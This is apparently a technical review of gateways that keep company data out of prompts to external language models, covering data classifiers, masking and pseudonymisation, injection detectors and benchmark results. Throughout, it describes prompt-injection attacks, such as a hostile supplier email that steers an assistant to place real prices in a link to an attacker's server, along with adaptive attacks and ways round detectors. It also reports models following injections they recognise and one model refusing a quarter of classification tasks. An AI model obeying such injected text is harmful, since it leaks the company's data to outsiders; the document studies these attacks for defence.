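The dataset contained 2,000 synthetic prompts, 982 of which the system was supposed to block: 412 with credentials or personal data, 298 with confidential business information and 272 injection attempts. Many prompts came from shared templates, so the researchers kept each family of templates within one part of the data to avoid tuning the policy on near-copies of the test prompts. They then froze the policy and ran it once on 927 test prompts.

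It stopped 355 of the 368 prompts it should have, or 96.5%, counting "review" as a stop. It also stopped 17 of the 559 harmless prompts, a false-alarm rate of 3.0%. Park and colleagues sorted the 30 errors as follows.

| Error | Number | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| **Misses** | **13** | |
| Credential mentioned but not quoted | 5 | "use the prod key from vault" |
| Confidential data without a marking | 4 | Business data |
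| Disguised injection | 2 | Encoded attempts to override the policy |
| Partial details that combine | 2 | Fields that are sensitive together |
| **False alarms** | **17** | |
| Question about a procedure | 7 | How to rotate API keys |
| Realistic test values | 5 | Data clearly labelled as a test |
| Korean words that resemble a marking | 3 | Ordinary uses of the words |
| Excessive caution | 2 | "don't commit", with no secret present |

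Some of these errors matter much more than others. A developer who writes "use the prod key from vault" has not disclosed the key, so those five misses would have revealed very little to the model provider. The four prompts with unmarked business data are more worrying, because the price passage and the salary note are also unmarked by the time they reach the gateway. Park and colleagues do not report how many of the confidential test prompts lacked a marking. If most had one, the miss rate on unmarked text could be far above the overall 3.5%.

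Some of the false alarms may come from the policy rather than the model. Under the policy, the model should block test credentials that follow a real format but allow values that are obviously synthetic. A clearly labelled test key with a realistic format fits both rules.

The result also depends heavily on the model. According to the abstract, the same policy stopped 86.4% to 96.5% of the prompts across four models, but the paper's results include one at 64.1%.

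| Model | Should-block prompts stopped | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 96.5% | 3.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89.7% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.4% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 14.7% |

The paper's limitations section gives the full range. A company that kept the same policy but switched from the best of these models to the worst would have about ten times as many misses, so it needs to repeat the test with each new model.

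The policy's format and wording also affect the results. With the main model, the same rules written in JSON stopped 92.7% of the prompts and caused fewer false alarms (1.3%). A one-line instruction to classify the prompt stopped only 60.1%.

The main model returned valid JSON for 834 of the 927 prompts, and the researchers used a fallback method to extract a decision from the other 93 answers. The fail-closed design they describe would have blocked all 93 of those prompts, a tenth of the total, so a strict deployment could have a much higher false-alarm rate than 3.0%.

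Park and colleagues also report a perfect score on a separate set of 217 prompts that the policy's author had never seen. At the main test's error rate, a set of that size would produce about seven errors, so this set was probably easier, and the result on the 927 prompts is the better guide.

The 96.5% rate covers injection attempts as well as data leaks. The rate for data leaks alone is probably similar. If the main test had the same mix as the full set, about 102 of the 368 prompts were injections, and the system stopped about 96% of the rest.

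A more serious limit is that the test covers only single prompts typed by a user, without retrieved documents. The prompt in the supplier example is longer and mixes four segments with different rules, and its hostile instruction is in an email the buyer did not write. Park and colleagues also ran no dedicated adversarial test, in which someone who knows the policy tries to get around it. Their figure is encouraging for prompts from careless developers, but it does not show how often the method would fail on prompts that an outsider has partly written.

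### Benchmarks on longer and mixed documents

Personal-data detectors have had more testing, though much of it on short texts. According to Brynjólfsson and colleagues, the typical sample in three popular test collections contains between three and seven annotated items. RedactionBench has 200 documents of up to ten pages, with a median of 108 items per document, and over half are based on real sources. These documents are closer to what a gateway receives when an assistant retrieves several files.

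The benchmark separates items that a detector should always hide, such as passwords, from items whose sensitivity depends on the situation. A detector scores higher for hiding items in the first group and lower for hiding harmless text, with a maximum score of 1. Among 35 models, the best large language models averaged 0.71, and OpenAI's Privacy Filter scored 0.58.

Brynjólfsson and colleagues also asked 85 people to do the task. The participants hid 89.4% of the items that should always be hidden, but only 47.7% of the items that depend on the situation. Some hid nearly all of the situation-dependent items, while others hid almost none. Such items may have no correct answer until a company writes one down, and a detector that matches a benchmark's labels may still break the company's rules.

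Changing the labels in a test set can greatly change a detector's score. Hsu and Berlin scored the same predictions from their model against an existing collection's original labels and against their own. Recall for social security numbers was 0.237 with the original labels and 0.923 with the new ones. Many of the original labels marked a bare number as sensitive although nothing in the sentence indicated what it was, and the new definition requires such evidence. Two other language models judged a sample of the disputed labels, and their judgments matched Hsu and Berlin's in about 70% of cases. This supports the new definition but does not settle which labels are right, so a recall figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the labels were made.

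*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal et al., 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. The records, up to 4,000 tokens long, included emails, chats, support tickets and logs. Presidio, a widely used open-source tool that combines patterns with a named-entity model, found only 7% of the most sensitive items, which included religion, health and criminal records. GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%, and newer models may do better. The gap is unsurprising, since no pattern describes someone's religion. It may be smaller in real text, because the synthetic records tend to state such facts plainly.

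Models also do worse on specialist text. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested that model on 32 datasets using F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines recall with the share of flagged items that are correct. It scored 0.855 on a general collection of synthetic personal data, but 0.554 on English financial documents, 0.464 on medical text and 0.453 on legal text. It found only 49% of the personal data in the financial documents. Uppala attributes this to missed details in ordinary prose, such as employers' names and descriptions of benefits. The salary note in the supplier example is also ordinary prose of this kind.

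The medical and legal scores understate how well detectors perform. De Bourcy and colleagues point out that those datasets count only data about the person who wrote the text, so correctly finding someone else's name counts as an error.

*PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) tested eight published detectors on a merged collection with 48 types of data. Presidio came first, but all eight scored below 0.14. In the comparison by Vats and colleagues, Presidio came last. The rankings differ mainly because Presidio was compared with different detectors. Jha tested mostly general named-entity models, which recognise people and places but few of the 48 types. Neither ranking is of much use to a company whose data and candidate detectors are different.

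Even with perfect detection, the system would still have to decide which sensitive data the user's question requires. In *PII-Bench*, Shen (2026) found that models detect basic personal data adequately but are poor at judging which of it is needed. The buyer's question requires the prices but not anyone's salary. These benchmarks also concentrate on personal data, so they provide little evidence of how well a detector would find the prices.

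### Detectors that do not run on every route

A product may offer all these detectors but use only some of them on a given route. *Fix Purview DLP Paste to Browser Blocks on AI Sites* (Bertram, 2026) explains that when an employee pastes text into a chatbot in a web browser, Purview classifies the clipboard on the employee's computer, where only pattern-based detectors run. Rules that rely on exact data matching, named entities, trained classifiers or credential classifiers never fire on a paste, and Microsoft says this is by design.

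The source file's label does not help either, because Purview evaluates pasted text independently of the file it came from. A company that protects its customer list by exact matching therefore has no protection against someone pasting it into a public chatbot, unless a pattern-based rule also covers the list. As with Copilot's label rule, the problem shows up only in testing. Bertram recommends pasting synthetic data and checking that the log records a block.

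In its announcement, Cloudflare lists prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity but does not say whether its topic classifiers would inspect requests from an assistant that a company built itself. A gateway is a more natural place to inspect those requests. Sasidharan and colleagues report that PayPal's gateway combines pattern matching with a model that reads context.

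## Blocking, masking or replacing what was found

After a data classifier finds protected data, the gateway has to act on it before the prompt leaves the company. Its action affects both what the model provider sees and how useful the answer is.

### A request through PayPal's gateway

According to Sasidharan and colleagues, PayPal's gateway first collects the whole request in memory, because the name of the chosen model is in the body. It identifies the caller, checks that the caller may use that model, and obtains a vendor credential that the application never sees. If the use case requires DLP, the gateway then scans the text with its pattern rules and detection model.

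DLP policies vary because use cases differ in the data they handle and in how many false alarms are acceptable. The strictest policy blocks any request in which the detectors find protected data. A redaction policy masks or removes the detected text and sends the rest. A pseudonymisation policy replaces each detected value with a surrogate, a realistic false value in the same format. The gateway keeps the originals while it handles the request and restores them in the model's response.

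AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists blocking, masking with tags such as {NAME}, and a detect mode that records findings but lets the text through. Detect mode is useful for counting false alarms before a rule takes effect.

Sasidharan and colleagues state that detection is probabilistic, so DLP reduces exposure but does not guarantee that every sensitive value is kept from the vendor. They do not report how much delay detection adds. The overhead they report, a median of 4 milliseconds and 11 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, covers only core request steps such as identifying the caller and rewriting the request. A model that reads every prompt could add far more. Xia and Park (2026) tested *SlotGuard*, a similar tool for AI agents, and measured a median delay of 14 microseconds per turn for rule-based replacement and 742 milliseconds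 for an optional detection model.

### The three actions on the supplier's prices

Suppose the buyer's question about the supplier retrieves one line each from the price file and the misplaced salary note, and the detectors find every protected value. The price file also gives the renewal date, which the company does not protect.

| Action | Text the provider receives | Answer the buyer receives |
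|---|---|---|
| None | Part 7731: 14.20, last year 13.60. Brandt's pay: 68,000. | The renewal date, and "The price rose 4.4%, from 13.60 to 14.20." |
| Block | Nothing | A notice that company policy blocked the question |
| Redact | Part 7731: [PRICE], last year [PRICE]. [NAME]'s pay: [SALARY]. | The renewal date, but no comparison |
| Pseudonymise | Part 7731: 52.81, last year 71.09. Keller's pay: 41,300. | The renewal date, and "The price fell 26%, from 13.60 to 14.20." |

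Blocking is the safest action, and it also keeps the hostile email away from the model. But it denies the buyer the renewal date because of a salary unrelated to the question.

Redaction keeps the renewal date but removes the detected prices, so the buyer cannot get the comparison. It protects the detected values against both kinds of leak, because the model cannot put a price it never received into a link.

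With pseudonymisation, the model compares two false prices and correctly calculates that the second is 26% lower. The gateway then restores the real prices but leaves "fell 26%" unchanged because that figure is not a surrogate, so the buyer receives the right prices with the wrong percentage. Sasidharan and colleagues recommend pseudonyms for conversational uses and warn that redaction can distort a task, for example when a model has to apply an age rule to a masked date. A false date of birth could distort that task just as badly.

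Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) recorded an error of this kind in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*. In a question about the euro rising from $1.36 to $1.40, they replaced the two rates with numbered placeholders, and the model concluded that the euro had fallen.

Replacements that keep different values distinct still did better in the wider results. On a test of multi-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini scored 0.73 with the original text, 0.70 with numbered placeholders and 0.52 with the same marker for every replaced item. On a test of answering from supplied documents, which is closer to a company assistant's work, its score fell from 0.80 to 0.32 even with numbered placeholders. The models are old, and the masking tool replaced far more than private data, including "Earth" and "Sun" in a question about eclipses. A gateway that masks only prices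 would probably do less damage. Telling the model that the text had been anonymised made no consistent difference.

### Replacements that preserve a comparison

Some replacements hide values but keep the relations between them. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) offers a mode that shifts all the dates in a document by the same secret number of days, which usually preserves their order and the time between them. This can move a past date into the future, so the mode either limits the shift or moves the stated current date by the same amount.

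A company could similarly multiply all prices by one secret factor. With a factor of 2.5, the provider would see 35.50 and 34.00, and the model would still calculate the correct rise of 4.4%. But anyone who knew one real price could work out the factor and recover all the others. The model would also calculate the increase as 1.50 instead of 0.60, and the gateway would have no stored original for that figure.

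A safer method is to keep the arithmetic inside the company. In *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a remote model wrote database queries that contained references instead of patient identifiers. A trusted local program then inserted the real values and ran the queries. In a test with hospital records, this local step raised the share of correct final answers from 4.8% to 84.2%. For the buyer, the model could write a formula that compares two price references, and the company's own software could calculate the result.

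The software must mask tool results again before the next round, because they can reintroduce the real values. In a shopping test, masking without this step exposed a protected value to the provider in up to 22.7% of trials. The version that did best on the hospital queries still exposed a protected value in 7% to 12% of the shopping trials, so the local model that selects what to hide remains a weak point.

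### Placeholders and realistic surrogates

If the gateway fails to restore a visible placeholder such as [PRICE_1], the buyer can see that something is missing, but a realistic surrogate such as 52.81 left in the answer looks like a real price. The surrogate may also match another number in the answer, such as a delivery charge, which the gateway would then replace by mistake.

Realistic surrogates have advantages, especially when the model has to use tools. Xia and Park gave four models 200 tasks that involved values such as file paths and credentials. The success rate was 2.5% with generic redaction, 20.5% to 38.5% with typed placeholders, and 89.5% to 100% with SlotGuard, which preserves details such as file extensions and the format of an access key. Realistic surrogates may also be harder to reverse, though the evidence is a small difference in one short trial. In *SurrogateShield* (2026),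 a model that tried to recover the original values over 100 queries found none from surrogates and 1.53% from placeholders, perhaps because placeholders show where something is missing.

Restoration can be very reliable. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, tested his own engine with two small models on synthetic documents. In 760 English answers, the engine failed to restore only one placeholder correctly, even though the models had altered 65 placeholders, for example by dropping a bracket. In Russian, it restored only 94.6% of name placeholders correctly, mainly because it produced wrong grammatical forms of surnames. The models also invented placeholders, such as one for a second organisation that the document never named, and no software can restore these because they have no original value.

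Replacing names and numbers may still leave a person identifiable. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (Hu, Yu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a 67-year-old who had a stent fitted at a particular hospital three months ago and takes aspirin daily. In the supplier example, "the person who manages this contract" may identify Brandt just as well as the name does.

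### Restoring a price inside a hostile link

Under pseudonymisation, the model receives only the surrogates, so if it follows the hostile email's instructions, it writes a link ending in 52.81 and 71.09, which are meaningless to the attacker. The gateway then restores the originals before it returns the response. If it replaces every surrogate it finds, the link will end in 14.20 and 13.60, and the buyer will send the real prices to the attacker by clicking it.

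This is an inference from the published design, not a reported attack. Sasidharan and colleagues do not discuss prompt injection or say whether the gateway treats surrogates in links differently from those in ordinary text. PayPal may have a safeguard that the paper leaves out.

Other designs also don't address this case, because they mainly guard against a provider that runs the model correctly but may keep or study the prompts. The system in *PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) restores a placeholder only if its identifier is in a local table and passes consistency checks. SlotGuard checks that a placeholder exists, has the expected type and stays within its permitted scope. It rejected all 64 invalid attempts that Xia and Park constructed, and it stopped 23 of 24 inputs in a harder set. These checks help against invented placeholders, but they don't address the hostile link because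 its surrogates are genuine.

Predictable placeholders make the attack easier. The outsider can include a link in the email that ends in [PRICE_1], and the model only has to copy the link for the gateway to fill in the price. SlotGuard derives its identifiers from a secret key that changes with each session, so an outsider cannot guess them. However, the model could still insert the right identifier if the email contained an instruction to do so.

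The remedy is to check exit routes, such as links and tool calls, after restoring the real values. A search for the company's real prices can't find them while the link still contains surrogates. Once the prices are restored, the search finds them in a link to an unknown server, and the gateway can remove it. A stricter gateway would restore values only in the text the buyer reads, and leave surrogates in links and tool calls unless the company had approved the destination. Some legitimate links would then stop working, such as one that opens a customer's record by account number.

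The check also has to run before tool calls such as web searches. Disguising the data can work against the attacker. If the email tells the model to spell out the figures in words, the gateway may not recognise the surrogates, and the attacker will then receive the false prices.

### Streamed answers

Many assistants display an answer while the model is still writing it, which makes restoration and checking harder. A surrogate can arrive in two pieces, and a link is incomplete until its last character.

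Gateways scan streamed responses in different ways. Cloudflare collects the whole response before scanning it, so an employee sees nothing until the model has finished. A company can avoid the delay by scanning only requests, but then nothing checks the output. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a mode that delivers each piece immediately and blocks later pieces if the scan finds a problem. By then the employee's program may already have received a hostile link. This mode does not support masking. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway that checks only the input by default but can inspect streamed output in batches of, for example, 50 tokens. A link split between two batches could look harmless in each.

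A gateway could instead stream ordinary text with a delay long enough to recognise a complete surrogate, and hold back each link until it has restored and checked the whole address. The employee would notice only a brief pause.

### Checks that do not finish

PayPal's gateway rejects requests when a DLP check cannot complete or when the service that makes its access and policy decisions is unavailable. Sasidharan and colleagues argue that a data-protection rule doesn't count as a rule if it silently stops working during an outage. The gateway does let traffic continue when its metrics service fails.

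If the check fails closed, an outsider whose text makes the detector time out could block every question that retrieves that text. Letting requests through after a timeout would be worse, because the same text would then switch off the check. A partial scan must also count as unfinished, or an outsider could push the protected data past the point where the detector stops reading. Failing closed doesn't help when the check finishes but misses the data.

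A company can also send uncertain cases to a person, as Hu and colleagues' system does when it cannot establish that a text is safe to release. On one synthetic benchmark, the system released 67.5% of cases automatically, with no measured leaks. Having people review the remaining third would be far too slow for a chat assistant, but it could work for a few valuable documents.

### Traffic the gateway does not inspect

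Because PayPal's applications never hold vendor credentials, they cannot easily bypass the gateway using the company's own accounts. Employees can still paste text into personal chatbot accounts, however. Cloud Security Alliance's *How to Build AI Prompt Guardrails* warns that bans push employees towards unapproved AI tools. A rule that blocks too many harmless questions could have the same effect and send data where no company rule applies.

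Some traffic also passes through a gateway without a full check. PayPal's gateway streams voice-call audio without first collecting a request body, and Sasidharan and colleagues do not say what protects a card number that a caller reads aloud. Applications opt in to DLP through their configuration and a flag in the request, so PayPal's security staff would need to test what happens if an application omits the flag. Cloudflare does not decode images or attachments embedded in a request, so a scanned price list would get through. It also skips DLP when it returns a stored answer to a repeated question, so a new rule does not affect that answer until it expires.

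Logs can also hold copies of the sensitive data. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) recommends masking it after assembling the prompt but before calling the model, so that the provider, the application's logs and its debugging traces all receive the same placeholders. Masking at a separate gateway is too late if the application has already logged the full prompt.

### One string without origins

The application might join the buyer's question, the price file, the salary note and the email into one string. If the gateway had the source of each segment, it could remove the salary note, replace the prices and leave out the email. Without that information, it has to rely on the wording, and a single salary figure may block the whole question. The log may then record that the gateway found a salary but not which file contained it, so nobody moves the note to the right folder.

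Restoration also depends on who may see each value. The buyer is entitled to see the prices but not Brandt's salary. If the gateway replaces both with placeholders and the model's output includes the salary's placeholder, restoration will show the buyer the real figure. The gateway needs to redact the salary permanently and make only the price replacements reversible, but the string "68,000" alone doesn't indicate which treatment applies.

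The application often has information that the gateway can only infer. *Redacting Personal Data* points out that a service usually has the name of the person whose record it is handling, so it can replace that name without relying on a model to detect it. Kong lets administrators choose which parts of a conversation to inspect, but this helps little if the application puts the question and all the retrieved text in the same message.

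The gateway also cannot detect that an outsider wrote the email, so it would have to recognise the hostile instruction from its wording to keep that instruction from the model.

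## Recognising hostile instructions in retrieved text

Without a record of where the hostile email came from, the gateway has to rely on an injection detector to recognise it. The EchoLeak email got past the detector Microsoft was running in Copilot, so a company needs to know how often its own detector will miss hostile instructions.

### How detectors reach a verdict

Many injection detectors are small language models trained on examples of hostile and harmless text. The detector scores each text from 0 to 1, and the company chooses the threshold above which text counts as hostile. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares fifteen of these detectors. All but one have fewer than 600 million parameters, which makes them small enough to run on every retrieved passage.

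A general-purpose language model can do the same job when prompted to act as a judge. Liu gave two such models the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the first word of the answer. In principle, seeing the request should help the judge, because "send the figures to this address" is harmless if the user asked for exactly that.

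Other detectors examine a model's internal activity while it processes the text. *AlignSentinel* (2026) uses attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, to sort text into instructions that fit the user's task, instructions that do not, and plain data. This requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its model from a provider would usually have to run a second, open-weight model for detection.

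Detectors also differ in how much they read at once. Liu's setup screens each tool result before it enters the prompt. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, also score each retrieved page before admitting it, based on both signs of hostile instructions and the page's relevance to the search. Checking passages separately lets the application drop the email and keep the price file. A detector that reads the whole prompt has a harder task, because it must distinguish hostile instructions from the developer's system instructions and the buyer's question.

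Long prompts are also harder to check, because the detectors in Liu's comparison read between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time and most leave the rest unchecked. A gateway therefore has to split a long prompt and check every piece, which gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate is 1% per piece and the errors are independent, a harmless prompt of twenty pieces would trigger at least one alarm 18% of the time.

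### Requests that people write to each other

Business emails often contain instructions. A real supplier might write, "Please check the attached prices and send us the current figures by Friday." The supplier is addressing the buyer, but a model that reads the message has no reliable way to establish that. An attacker could write the same sentence. Whether it is hostile depends on who wrote it and what the buyer asked for, and the model cannot determine either from the wording alone.

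Detectors that look for telltale phrases often miss hostile instructions that avoid those phrases. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that pattern-based detection caught 95% to 100% of attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions or send data out, but only 35% to 45% of subtler attacks without such keywords.

Making a detector tolerate ordinary requests can create the same gap. Liu told the judges not to flag normal requests between people, and one judge caught only 1% of the injections that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu did not try other wordings, so the instruction may not be the cause. The result still matters for the supplier example, where the email is meant to add a link to the answer.

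A stricter detector blocks more harmless mail. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) warns that a detector can appear to work well when tested on attacks and plain text, yet block realistic harmless messages because they contain words common in attacks. According to *AlignSentinel*, most test collections contain only hostile instructions and harmless text without instructions. These collections don't test how a detector would treat a purchasing inbox, where much of the mail consists of harmless instructions.

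### Detection rates that do not carry over

Liu's comparison used tool results from AgentDojo and τ-bench, two collections of simulated tasks for AI agents. Liu first replayed the correct tool calls without a model, which produced results that were certain to be harmless. Liu then inserted published attacks, replayed the calls, and labelled a result as hostile if it differed from the clean version. A third collection, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and programming questions with attacks inserted.

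The table shows some of the results. The false-alarm column uses each detector's default threshold. For the other columns, Liu set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless items in that collection.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta, larger version) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
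| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

PIGuard would be the obvious choice based on the BIPIA results alone, but it is close to useless on AgentDojo. Liu found the likely reason in PIGuard's published training data, which includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The attacks in the BIPIA test were new to PIGuard, but they came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of document as those in the training data.

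Training on an attack's text did not by itself help a detector recognise that attack inside a tool result. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu used with τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside tool results, PIGuard detected the attacks from its training data 52.1% of the time and the other nine 55.8% of the time. Horizon-Labs's training data included none of the test attacks, yet it had the best results on both agent collections because its training examples were instructions planted in documents and tool results.

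BIPIA is the most relevant of the three collections to the hostile email, and PIGuard was the only detector that caught more than 57.2% of the attacks in it. The attacks that were hardest to detect asked for something unrelated to the user's task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, and the next best detector caught 39%.

False alarms were much more consistent. Detectors that often flagged harmless results in AgentDojo tended to do so in τ-bench as well. But their false-alarm rates on ordinary prose were a poor predictor of their rates on tool results. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool results. Because a single false alarm is enough to stop a task, it would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. PIGuard gave its highest score to a record that contained only the message "Password updated."

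A company can easily measure a detector's false-alarm rate by running it on the company's own harmless traffic, in the exact format the gateway receives, because the format can affect the rate. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's records cut PIGuard's false-alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and barely changed the share of attacks it caught at its default threshold.

The test sample has to be large enough and separate from the one used to set the threshold. Liu set and tested the 1% threshold on the same items, which makes every detector look better than it is. When Zhou and colleagues set a threshold for at most 0.5% false alarms and tested it on new searches, the false-alarm rate was 0.59% to 0.65%. *PVDetector* (2026) set its 1% limit on 100 harmless queries, where 1% is a single query, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

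### Injections from real websites

Most test collections use attacks that researchers wrote. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 38,675 attacked web pages, 32,187 of which contain injections that a deployed browser agent encountered on live sites. Each page has a copy without the injection, so a detector cannot score well just by learning which topics attacked pages tend to cover.

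They tested sixteen general models as detectors, along with their own small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard. The table gives results for web pages in HTML format. The catch rates are estimates calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm figures.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
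| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% |

A company could hardly deploy a detector that blocks one harmless page in five or even one in seven. Opus 5.5 is more usable but misses a fifth of the attacks.

Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 25% to 30% of the pages. Among the pages it did classify, its false-alarm rate on HTML was 6.5%. If each refusal counts as an alarm, as it would at a gateway that fails closed, the rate rises to 23.6%.

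BrowseSafe-Guard's excellent figures need the same caution as PIGuard's, because Chen and colleagues trained it on 29,500 page pairs from the same collection. Its false-alarm rate also rose to 7.4% when the same pages were in Markdown, a simpler text format.

How the attacks were selected probably raises every catch rate. A page entered the collection only if GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each asked twice whether it contained an injection, answered yes at least four times out of six. The collection therefore lacks attacks subtle enough to get past those models. GPT-5.5's 98% catch rate is also partly circular, because its own answers helped determine which pages counted as attacks.

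The collection process also gives some indication of how common false alarms are in real use. The browser agent's own classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages. Chen and colleagues added pages that matched suspicious patterns and removed duplicates, and the vote confirmed 58,036 of the remaining pages. Even if the classifier had flagged every confirmed page, about nine in ten of its alarms would have been unconfirmed. Some rejected pages may have held real attacks, but most alarms were probably false.

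### Attackers who revise their text

All the detection rates so far come from fixed attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker can revise an attack after it fails. Chen and colleagues built software that runs an injection against an agent in an isolated environment, checks whether the attack succeeded, and revises the text if it failed. They ran it against seven models on 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts per task.

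| Model | Original injection | After revision | Goal within the answer | Goal requiring an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |

The attacks succeeded against the other three models on 93% to 96% of tasks. After revision, GPT-5.5 did much worse than Sonnet 5, although it looked like the safest of the seven models in the first column.

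The last two columns split the revised attacks by goal. Even the more resistant models were far easier to steer when the attacker wanted only to change the answer. Changing the answer is enough for the supplier's hostile email to work, because the prices leak through a link in the answer.

The software could examine what the agent did with each failed attempt, which an outsider usually can't do. An attacker who emails a company sees at most whether the link is ever opened. But they can often subscribe to the same commercial assistant and test their attacks there.

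These tests targeted the models, so they show what can happen after a detector misses an attack. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested the detectors themselves, using reworded attacks as a simple form of adaptation. It counted a rewording as a full success only if it still worked on the target model, because text that looks innocent to a detector may also be too weak to steer the model. The rewording used no knowledge of the detectors' internals, so the paper treats its results as a lower bound. For the same reason, Liu describes the detection rates in the fifteen-detector comparison as upper bounds.

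LLMail-Inject, a public challenge run by Microsoft, used an email assistant with retrieval and several defences, a setup close to the supplier example. To succeed completely, an attack had to get its email retrieved, pass the defences, and make the assistant call the right tool with the right destination and content. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* reports that 0.814% of submissions did so in the first phase and 0.337% in the second.

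Those percentages are calculated over all submissions, including failed drafts, and an attacker needs only one success. Accuracy can also be misleading here, because a classifier that predicted failure for every submission would be more than 99% accurate but would never identify a successful attack.

### When the detector misses and the model decides

A missed injection does harm only if the model follows it. Developers publish some evidence on this in system cards, which describe a new model's test results.

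The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much the setting matters. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, that figure would have reached 86% after ten attempts, so some scenarios must have been much more resistant than others. A company therefore cannot work out its exposure to a persistent attacker from the single-attempt rate.

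Newer models resist injected instructions better. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, cites the system card for Claude Fable 5, in which adaptive attacks in coding had a success rate of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts allowed per scenario. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection.

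A low injection success rate in coding or a record benchmark score does not show how often injections would succeed against an assistant that answers questions from company mail. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 resisted injection better than Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 was the most resistant model in the adaptive test by Chen and colleagues, but injections still succeeded on 30.7% of the tasks.

A model may also follow an injection that it can recognise. Chen and colleagues asked fifteen models to classify a page and, in a separate run, to carry out a task on it. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed the injection, the same model flagged it as an attack in the classification run. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages.

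That is far above the 2.1% for Sonnet 5 with the original injections in the adaptive test, but the two experiments measured success differently. In the classification comparison, an attack succeeded if another model judged that the response or tool calls had followed the injection at all. In the adaptive test, the attack had to achieve a specific goal. The attack success rate for one model can therefore differ by a factor of ten depending on the definition.

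### A data classifier that reads the outsider's text

PolicyGuard and similar tools use a language model to check whether a prompt contains protected data. If the prompt includes retrieved text, an outsider may have written part of what that model reads. The hostile email could then affect whether the model flags the price file as protected, as well as how the assistant answers.

The email might contain an instruction telling the classifier what verdict to give, which the classifier could follow for the same reason an assistant could. Or it might contain a false description of the data, such as a statement that the figures come from a public catalogue. An injection detector would find no instruction in that sentence. A good data classifier is meant to use context, so the false description exploits correct behaviour.

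Classifying each passage in a separate call removes most of this risk, however easily the classifier can be steered. If the classifier receives only the price file, the email cannot influence its verdict on the prices. The email can still affect the verdict on itself, but it contains no company data.

It does not hold where an outsider wrote part of the protected item. In an email thread, for example, a buyer's reply with confidential prices may sit directly above the supplier's original message. Separate calls also need access to the passages before the application joins them, or reliable markers of where each one begins and ends. They can miss details that are sensitive only in combination, such as part numbers in one passage and prices in another.

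A company can cover such combinations by also checking the whole prompt, and blocking it if either this check or the separate checks of its parts find protected data. The outsider's text could still cause a false alarm in the whole-prompt check, but it could not cancel a finding from the separate checks.

A strict output format, such as PolicyGuard's allow, block or review, stops the classifier from passing hostile text to the next component in its answer, if the gateway rejects any other answer. The format does not prevent a wrong verdict, because "allow" is a valid answer.

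Liu's judges used both measures. Each call covered a single tool result, and the score came only from "Yes" and "No". At a 1% false-alarm rate, the judges caught 54% to 78% of the injections in the two agent collections, fewer than the best trained detectors caught. The arrangement is therefore workable, but the result cannot show how much either measure protects a data classifier. Liu did not compare this arrangement with joined passages or free-form answers, and the judges were looking for hostile instructions rather than company data.

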